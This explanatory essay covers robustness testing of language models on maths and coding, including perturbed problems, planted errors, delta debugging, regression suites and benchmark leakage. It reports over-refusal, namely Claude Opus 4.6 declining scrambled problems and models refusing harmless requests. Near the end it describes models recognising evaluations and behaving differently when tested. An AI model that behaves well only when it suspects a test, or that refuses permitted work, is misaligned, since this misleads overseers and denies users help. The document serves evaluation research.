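Changing the numbers in a problem can expose a model that has memorized the answer, but not one that has memorized a method and applies it without checking that it fits. To distinguish the two, *MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes simple and hard edits to problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition-style questions. A simple edit leaves the original method working, while a hard edit, as *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) explains, changes few words but makes that method fail.

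In the pens question, asking for 18 pens instead of 12 is a simple edit. Making every fourth pack free is a hard edit, because multiplying the number of packs by the price no longer gives the right total. The target's answers might look like this:

| What the target does | 18 pens (right answer £12) | 12 pens, fourth pack free (right answer £6) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a memorized answer | £8 | £8 |
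| Repeats a memorized method | £12 | £8 |
| Finds the new problem too hard | £12 | Some other wrong figure |
| Solves each problem as asked | £12 | £6 |

The first two rows differ on the simple edit, so a suite needs both simple edits and hard variants. The second and third rows differ only in *which* wrong answer appears, so an accuracy score can't distinguish them. Testers can work out in advance what the old method would give on each hard variant, then count how many of the target's errors match it. Suppose a target fails 30 hard variants and 24 of its answers match the old method's. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this, since a model that just found the problems too hard should make a wider range of mistakes.

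Even this doesn't prove memorization, because a target could answer £8 by overlooking the clause about the free pack in a question it had never seen. Added difficulty could also explain the failures, since *MATH-Perturb* describes its hard variants as needing more difficult problem-solving skills. These results lack a comparison with new problems that need the same steps as the hard variants but don't resemble any published question. If the target solves those and fails the look-alikes, the resemblance is causing the failures.

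*GSM-Symbolic* has the same problem with its longer questions. One seed asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, which is $31. The version with two more clauses adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18. Gemma 2 9B fell from 79% to 68% with one extra clause and to 42% with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this accelerating fall fitted their view that the models were matching patterns. But they also note that an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step, and the second may add more work than the first. People find long problems harder too. The results for o1-preview, which stayed between 92% and 96% at every length, are a better reason to doubt that all models had this weakness, even then.

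### The same problem in a different form

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 fixed edits to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a demanding competition for American school students. The edits were meant to change the form of the problems but not the mathematics. Some reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others interleave two problems line by line, word by word or letter by letter, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. Three alter the vocabulary, for example by inserting "not not" before a number or defining "most" to mean "least". When an edit needed decoding, the prompt explained the rule. A program confirmed that each edit could be reversed exactly.

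The April 2026 study covered eight models. GPT-5.4's scores fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The open-weight models' scores fell by up to 54%, with Nemotron-7B losing 53% and Qwen3-30B 47%. All the models handled the changes in vocabulary fairly well. Edits that broke words into single letters did the most harm, and Qwen3 fell to zero on some of them. Even the stronger models did poorly on some edits. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the grid in rows, but 65% when it ran up and down in columns.

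Recalled answers can't explain these drops because the numbers and the logic stayed the same, so a model that had memorized the AIME answers would only need to recognize the problem. The edits probably make the problems harder for models, although Golikov and colleagues claim that they keep the difficulty constant because a person with pen and paper can undo them. Before starting on the mathematics, a model has to restore a long passage letter by letter, which is hard for language models because they read text in chunks of several letters. A model can therefore fail a problem because it can't restore the text, even if it is good at the mathematics.

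Testers could distinguish reasoning failures from failures to read the edited text by asking the target model only to restore the text. If it restores the problem correctly but solves the edited version less often than the original, its reasoning has suffered. If it can't restore the text, a wrong answer shows little about its reasoning. The models also had at most 32,000 tokens for each response, and an unfinished response counted as wrong. On the edit that writes the text around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems, so some of its attempts may have run out of room.

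In a second experiment, which required no decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems into one prompt, in their original form, and scored only the last. The open-weight models did worse on it as the number of earlier problems grew, and the frontier models held up better. In the middle and late layers of the models they could inspect, between 10% and 16.5% of the attention went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. They attribute the drop in performance to this attention. It is plausible that the model's own earlier working distracted it, but they didn't show that the attention caused the errors. Deleting that working before the model starts the last problem would be a simple test.

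How a task is described can matter in programming too. In *Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (February 2026), Paul, Zhu and Bayley looked for the smallest change to a coding task's description that makes a model write an incorrect program. They considered a model more robust if the change needed was larger on average. They tested four old models, Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B, and found lower robustness on more complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading, where a program does several things at once.

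Task difficulty could partly explain this pattern. If a model writes a correct program 98% of the time, two runs on the same description will differ in correctness about 4% of the time. If it succeeds 60% of the time, they will differ 48% of the time. A search for a small edit to the description that makes the model fail will therefore succeed sooner on a hard task, even if the wording has no effect.

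### Is a refusal a reasoning failure?

Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52% on the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, about as large as the drops of the weakest open-weight models. Golikov and colleagues read its responses and found that the cause was its refusal to answer most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its safeguards, but they didn't test this.

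A refusal is a failure for someone who wanted the answer, but it doesn't show that the model can't do the mathematics. Results are therefore clearest when right answers, wrong answers and refusals are counted separately. Suppose a target gets 46 of 100 variants right and 2 wrong, and refuses 52. Its accuracy is 46% if refusals count as failures and 96% on the variants it answered. The 96% may be too high, since the target may have refused the variants it was least likely to get right. Had it attempted all 100, it would have scored somewhere between 46% and 98%, and the results don't narrow that range. The benchmark's main chart uses one shade for "refusals or failed answers", so readers can't calculate these figures from it.

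The guidance policy has to specify how to score a refusal, since in a suite like LEST a refusal is a pass.

To find out what triggers the refusals, testers could scramble ordinary sentences that contain no mathematics and ask the model only to restore them. If it refuses these as often as the scrambled maths problems, the scrambling is the trigger. Testers could also send the maths problems unscrambled, with the same decoding instructions, to check whether the instructions alone cause the refusals.

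### Errors planted in the working

The suites described so far give the model a problem and have it work out the whole solution. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, March 2026) instead gave the model the first few steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked it to finish. The baseline used correct steps, and the variant used the same steps with one of five changes. The study tested 13 models on 100 problems for each kind of change. The table gives the difference in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

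| Change to the given steps | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong sum | −58 | −35 | −25 | −7 | +1 | −18 |
| Different units | −33 | −7 | −20 | −8 | −2 | −9 |
| A false claim by "the problem author" | −7 | −17 | +2 | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| Missing steps | −15 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Extra facts | −6 | 0 | −4 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

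In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half. The planted step gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o mini halved that and answered 27 instead of 28. On a different problem, Gemini 3 Flash flagged the incorrect figure as a typo and gave the right answer. Mistral Large corrected the same error without saying where it was.

This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that models accept wrong premises. Each model could finish the problem when the given steps were right, and the question hadn't changed, so difficulty can't explain much of the drop. Larger models were much harder to mislead with a wrong sum, although Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of several models because the companies don't publish them.

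The paper doesn't mark Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 96% to 61% as significant, which is puzzling. Only four of its 100 original answers were wrong, so at most four could have improved, and McNemar's statistic must be at least 28, well above the threshold for significance. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, so at most one answer improved, and the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance is between 1.6% and 3.9%. That would be significant if it were the only test, but we would expect about three such results by chance among the 65 combinations of model and change, so it is only weak evidence that GPT-5.2 sometimes accepts a bad step.

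The other rows need more caution. Many of the questions don't say which units the answer should be in, so some answers marked wrong for their units may be right, as Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge. The false claims were also often absurd. One said that the problem's author thinks three-quarters of 4,000 is −8,528. Such claims are easy to reject, so a more plausible wrong answer, such as 3,200, would be a better test.

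The extra facts may have done no harm because these variants kept the original solution and scattered irrelevant remarks through it, so a model could copy the answer. In one of the published examples, about two people's ages, the solution gives Rachel's age as 19, then adds that her favourite number is 19. The lack of harm therefore doesn't contradict *GSM-Symbolic*, which found that irrelevant facts distracted small models.

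The task may also have been ambiguous, because completing someone's solution can mean building on the steps as given. A suite like this could include the instruction "correct any mistakes in the working" in both the baseline and the variant prompts. A target model that still carried the error forward would then be failing to follow the instruction.

### Instructions that go against habit

Training also gives models habits that can produce a wrong answer even when the model understands the question. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions whose instructions go against such habits. An invented example is "Give a wrong answer to this question: pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack, so what do 12 pens cost?" A model that answers £8 has solved the problem but ignored the instruction.

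A model that fails to follow an unusual instruction may be recalling a habitual way of responding rather than a particular solution. The failure rate on unusual instructions isn't enough to show this, since a weak model may be bad at following instructions of any kind. Each unusual instruction therefore needs an ordinary one for comparison, such as "Give the right answer". If a model follows 97% of the ordinary instructions and 70% of the unusual ones, habit is a good explanation for most of the gap, provided the unusual instructions are no harder to understand or carry out.

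### What the original scores hid

The planted errors revealed the largest hidden difference between models. Gemma 3 4B finished 95% of the problems and GPT-5.2 finished 99% when the steps they were given were correct, but they scored 39% and 92% when the steps contained a wrong sum. The ordinary AIME scores also did not show that Claude Opus 4.6 would decline scrambled problems, or that Qwen3-30B would lose nearly half its accuracy. These differences would matter when choosing a model to check students' working or read badly formatted documents.

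The evidence that models do well on school maths by memorizing questions is much weaker. With new names and numbers in the questions, GPT-4o lost 0.1 points in 2024 and o1-mini gained 1.5. Some smaller models did lose accuracy, but part of that loss came from the new questions having larger numbers. Irrelevant clauses also lowered accuracy, but the drop almost vanished when an audit removed the ambiguous clauses. In the MedPerturb re-analysis, a better comparison similarly removed most of an apparent weakness.

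When frontier models do as well on the variants as on the seeds, the result is limited evidence of robustness. Apple published the *GSM-Symbolic* templates and variants, so later models may have been trained on them. School problems can also reveal few weaknesses in a model that already gets 95% of them right. Edits to the harder AIME problems still revealed Gemini's 34-point gap between rows and columns.

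None of these studies tested agents, which carry out long tasks by acting on the results of their own earlier steps. The tests with planted errors come closest, because an agent's earlier results can also be wrong. But an agent may take hundreds of steps, and an unnoticed mistake can affect every step after it.

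## Using the results and keeping the suite useful

In the invented test of 360 shop problems, the target got 45 problems right as seeds and wrong once the testers added an irrelevant price. Suppose the checkers have confirmed all 45 failures. A developer can do little with 45 separate wrong answers, and a user can't tell from them which questions to avoid. *ProbeLLM* distinguishes a failure case, one wrong output, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. To find failure modes, the testers group the failures, reduce them, and check whether the pattern predicts new ones.

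### From failures to a finding

The testers first sort the variants by topic and by type of edit.

| Group | Variants | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationery | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |
| Other goods | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |
| Added price is for a pack | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| Added price is for a single item | 270 | 15 | 6% |

The failures seem to depend on the type of price, not the topic. More than half of them involve stationery, but so do more than half of the variants.

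Deciding how finely to group failures is hard. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared two ways of grouping 961 AI agent failures. One of its eight fixed categories, incomplete work, held 264 of them. A finer grouping, based on written descriptions of the errors, spread those 264 over 163 groups. "Incomplete work" is too vague to act on, but the finer groups held fewer than two of these failures each on average, often too few to show a pattern.

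If the testers try enough groupings, one will look striking by chance. To guard against this, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, list yes/no properties of the questions before looking at the errors, then split the questions into two sets. In the first set, they look for properties that go with a higher or lower error rate, and shuffle the labels to see how large a difference chance can produce. They report a pattern only if it goes in the same direction in the second set and differs there by at least ten percentage points.

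In a test of this method on 160 questions about codes in linked tables, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the questions with a long chain of lookups wrong, and 7.5% of the others. The method confirmed six patterns, but five involved long chains, so those five probably reflect one weakness. It confirmed no patterns on samples of 115 to 160 questions from two public benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with samples of this size, the method detected a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and a difference had to be at least 36 points to be detected 80% of the time.

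Next, the testers reduce a failed variant to the smallest change that still causes the failure. Suppose one variant of the pens question adds "Notebooks, which are on the shelf by the door, come in packs of five at £5 a pack."

1. Split the added text into pieces. Here they are the shelf, the pack size and the price.
2. Remove a piece, and check that the question still makes sense and the answer is still £8.
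3. Run the target several times on the shorter version. If it still fails, leave the piece out. Otherwise put it back.
4. Stop when removing any one of the remaining pieces makes the failure disappear.

If the target still fails when the problem leaves out the shelf, but succeeds when it leaves out either the notebooks' pack size or their price, a second price for a pack is probably triggering the failure.

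Software testers call this delta debugging, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) credits the standard algorithm to Zeller and Hildebrandt. According to *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), developers first used it to shorten Mozilla browser bug reports, which often contained long web pages full of irrelevant material. The shortened input is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single piece makes the failure disappear. It may not be the smallest possible, since removing two pieces together sometimes preserves the failure when removing either one alone doesn't.

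In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same method on harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In one example, they found that the word "kill" caused the refusal of a question about stopping a Python process.

Reduction is less reliable when the same input can produce different outputs. As in an adaptive search, more attempts mean more chance failures, so the testers need to run the final version again. Trying 20 versions of each of 45 failures, with five runs per version, would take 4,500 runs, so it makes sense to reduce only a few failures from each group.

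From this pattern, the testers predict that the target will fail more often when the irrelevant price is for a pack. They write this down, take 150 shop problems they haven't used before, and make two variants of each. One adds a price for a pack, and the other adds a price for a single item in a sentence of similar length. If the failure rates are 25% and 7%, the results support the prediction, although the gap is smaller than the original one. If they are 9% and 7%, the original gap was probably mostly chance. A further set could use prices such as "£5 for ten metres of rope" to test whether the failures are specific to packs or occur with any price for a quantity.

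Sometimes a score can predict a model's failures even though nobody can describe the pattern behind them. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) fixed a score based on a Qwen model's internal activity, then generated natural rewrites of 241 multiple-choice questions that the model had got right. Before anyone had seen the model's answers to the rewrites, the score helped identify which ones it would get wrong. But the search didn't find a new type of edit that testers could reuse. A score like this can help testers decide what to check first, but users can't learn from it what to avoid.

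### Rerunning the suite on new versions

*Regression testing* means repeating the same tests after a change to find out what the change broke. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed suite and running it automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the document-ranking method or much of the document collection changes. The new outputs have to pass the same checks as the old ones.

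A rise in the average score can hide new failures. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied *negative flips*, questions that the old version of a model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's right answers that are lost:

negative flip rate = Pr(new version wrong | old version right).

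In one maths problem, Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 gave the right weekly total, $7,425. Qwen3 gave $2,925, which is the income from 13 classes, so it probably counted only one weekday.

All six updates studied raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 points. Yet in the five updates between models of similar strength, the older version had solved 43 to 125 of the programming problems in HumanEval, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of those. These counts come from a single run of each model, so some of the new failures may be noise.

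Repeated runs help to separate real changes from noise. In this invented example, the testers ran each variant ten times on both versions.

| Variant | Old version, right out of 10 | New version, right out of 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens, with notebooks at £5 each | 1 | 10 | Repaired |
| Pens, every fourth pack free | 10 | 2 | New failure |
| Pens, reworded | 6 | 5 | Unstable |
| Candles, with matches sold in packs | 0 | 1 | Still failing |

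Software testers call the third kind a flaky test, which *Promptware Engineering* (2025) defines as one that passes and fails unpredictably with no change to the code. If each version were run only once, the reworded question would look repaired 20% of the time and newly broken 30%. A question can also look stable when it isn't, because five passes in a row may be luck. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) deals with this by using five runs of each prompt to predict which ones are worth running many more times.

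In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each on two pairs of small models. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but by Cacioli's rule it improved on 11.0% of the questions and got worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, improving on 15.3% of the questions and getting worse on 12.7%.

These percentages are probably too high because the rule, in effect, counts any change of two or more right answers out of ten. If a model has a constant 50% chance of getting a question right, its count will still change by that much about half the time. Cacioli based the rule on the average noise over all 2,000 questions, and most of those were always answered right or always answered wrong, which lowers the average. Still, 71% of Llama's changes and 84% of Qwen's were of at least four answers out of ten. Chance would produce a change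 that large no more than about 12% of the time, so much of the movement in both directions is probably real.

A stricter rule requires a change of at least five out of ten, which would happen at most about 4% of the time with an unchanged question. This still produces some false alarms in a suite of several hundred variants, so testers should rerun the flagged ones.

Running every question ten times is expensive. Rerunning only the questions on which the old version was unsure would save money, but Sheng and Lu's results suggest that this works only for some tasks. On one multiple-choice test, in 74% to 84% of comparisons, the old version was less confident about a question that the new version got wrong than about one that the new version still got right. On HumanEval, the figure was between 44% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%.

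Another option is to sample from groups of related tests. Muse, Briand and colleagues (*CASPER*, 2026) argue that one failed test reveals too little about a system and the overall score is too coarse. They form groups of similar tasks on which the old system mostly succeeded or mostly failed, run a few tasks from each group on the new system, and use its behaviour to decide which groups to test fully. On software repair tasks, this was faster than testing groups in random order at finding those where the new system did worse. In the pens suite, the edit types would be natural groups.

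A model can also change while its name stays the same. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider had made an unseen change, but ordinary variation between runs could explain the result just as well. Ten runs on each day would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

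### Does training on counterexamples fix the weakness?

Once the testers have found a pattern, the developer may want to train the model to remove it. Terragni notes that a fault inside the model may need fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples.

In *Logical Reasoning Testing of Intelligent Question Answering System* (2025), Shen, Li and colleagues tried this with a method called QALT. It replaces a phrase in the question, the accompanying passage or both with an equivalent description, and adds a sentence linking the phrase to the description. For example, a question about who started the IPCC Trust Fund becomes a question about who started the IPCC's only source of funding, preceded by a statement that the fund is that source. The answer should stay the same.

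Shen and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B, a small open model, on 4,500 question-and-answer pairs made this way. On variants of other questions, violations of the metamorphic relations fell from 22.33% to 14.37%. (That is a fall of 36%, although the paper puts it at 29.32%, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

The test used new questions but the same three edits, so the improvement may not extend to other edits. A model trained on 4,500 unedited pairs might have improved too, but there was no such model for comparison.

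Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*. They fine-tuned six programming models on tasks with altered letters, words or sentences, and measured how much of its score each model lost when the test tasks were altered. In one case, fine-tuning on altered tasks cut the loss from 78.2% to 8.2%, but fine-tuning on unaltered tasks cut it to 12.8%, so most of the gain came from practice at the task. Training on altered tasks also usually lowered scores on unaltered ones by one to three points, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

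There is less evidence on whether such gains extend to edit types left out of training. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that training on maths problems with irrelevant facts also helped with problems unlike those in the training set, especially when the facts were very distracting. But the test problems also contained irrelevant facts, so the edit type was not new.

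The best evidence for wider gains comes from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*. They trained one model both to write misleading hints for maths problems and to solve the problems despite them. The model's reward for writing a hint was its success rate without the hint minus its success rate with it. Average scores on seven maths benchmarks rose by 7 to 10 points, depending on the model's size, and they report that the benefit extends to other kinds of distracting context. The result is weak evidence about edits such as a new pricing rule, which are not distractions.

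A developer can test this by leaving one edit type out of training. Suppose that before training, the target fails 20% of the variants with an irrelevant price and 20% of those with a free pack. The developer trains one copy on irrelevant prices and another on the same number of ordinary shop problems. If the first copy then fails 8% of the irrelevant-price variants and 18% of the free-pack variants, while the second fails 18% of both, training on irrelevant prices has reduced failures on that edit type but given no extra benefit on free packs.

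### How a suite ages

After the testers publish a suite, its questions and answers may end up in the training data of later models, so a high score may reflect memory. The best protection is to hold back a random selection of the seeds before publication, so that the public and private sets are equally hard. If a later model gets 95% of 200 public variants right but only 80% of 200 private ones, the gap is far too large to be chance, and leakage is a likely cause. Private seeds don't stay private forever, because testing a commercial model means sending it the questions. The testers should keep the answers to themselves and check whether the provider may store or train on what they send.

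Fresh samples from a template also protect against memorized answers, but neither fresh samples nor private seeds help once a developer trains a model on the edit rules. The testers therefore need some *held-out edit families*, whole types of edit that they don't publish. If the published edits include irrelevant prices and free packs, a held-out family might change the currency halfway through the question. A held-out family will also become less useful once developers learn about it, so the testers should have a replacement ready.

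A suite also becomes less useful when models pass nearly all of it, as the frontier models already do with several fixed edits. If two models get 198 and 199 of 200 variants right, testers can't tell from the suite which is better. They can then choose harder seeds, make the edits more severe, or search for new questions as ArenaBencher does. The old suite is still worth running as a regression test, because a drop from 199 to 180 would be an important warning.

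Each edition should have a date, because scores from different editions aren't comparable. Suppose model A scores 80% on the 2026 edition and 70% on the 2027 edition, and model B scores 76% on the 2027 edition. B is ahead on the 2027 edition, but comparing its 76% with A's 80% would make it look worse. The testers should run A on the new edition while A is still available, since providers withdraw old models.

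Finally, a model may recognize that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognize whether it is in a test or in real use and to adjust its behaviour accordingly. The paper cites earlier work in which larger models were better at detecting tests.

It isn't clear whether altered items are easier to recognize as tests than ordinary ones. Some are very odd, such as the question about finding a penguin in Miami "quickly", and a long series of near-identical questions about pens would also look suspicious. But real users make typing errors and mention irrelevant things, so a tidy exam question may look more like a test than its untidy variant. The testers could mix seeds, variants and real users' questions, ask the target which ones come from a test, and compare how often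 it picks each kind. The results would be only a rough guide, because a model might recognize a test without reporting it, or guess only because someone asked.

A target model that recognizes a test may behave more carefully, and the effect on the results depends on what the suite measures. If the model is more careful on seeds and variants equally, the paired drop may hardly change, but both failure rates will be too low. If it recognizes the variants more often than the seeds, the drop will be too small as well. This matters most for safety tests, because a model could refuse harmful requests only when they look like a test.

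### What a report should state

An outsider can't judge a suite from a list of striking failures. This table shows what a report on the irrelevant-price test should contain.

| What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, policy and date fixed | The target solves shop problems of up to four steps. Policy fixed on 2 March 2026, before any run of the target. |
| Target and settings | Exact version, dates of the runs, full prompt, temperature and number of runs. |
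| Seeds | 400, drawn at random from the original test without regard to the target's answers. |
| Counts at each stage | 400 variants written, 40 rejected, 360 scored, 72 candidate failures. |
| Rejected variants | All 40 had wrong expected answers. Including them would raise the drop from 10 points to 17. |
| Baselines | 90% right on the seeds and 88% on harmless rewordings, against 80% on the variants. |
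| Interval | The variants scored 8.1 points below the rewordings (95% interval ±4.4). |
| Confirmed cases | 72 after two people read every candidate. The target had got the seed right in 45 of these. |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate them with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't specify the seeds, edit rules, number of tests, baselines or intervals, or how to confirm a failure. Developers can rely on codes of practice to show compliance until a harmonized European standard is published, so any such details would have to come from the codes or the standard.

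Full disclosure also conflicts with keeping seeds private. One compromise is to publish the policy, all the counts and a random sample of the variants, including some rejected ones, and let an independent checker see the rest. The testers can also publish a *hash* of the complete suite on the day they finalize it. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and even a small edit to the file would change the code. When the testers release the suite, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that they didn't change the questions after seeing the target's answers.
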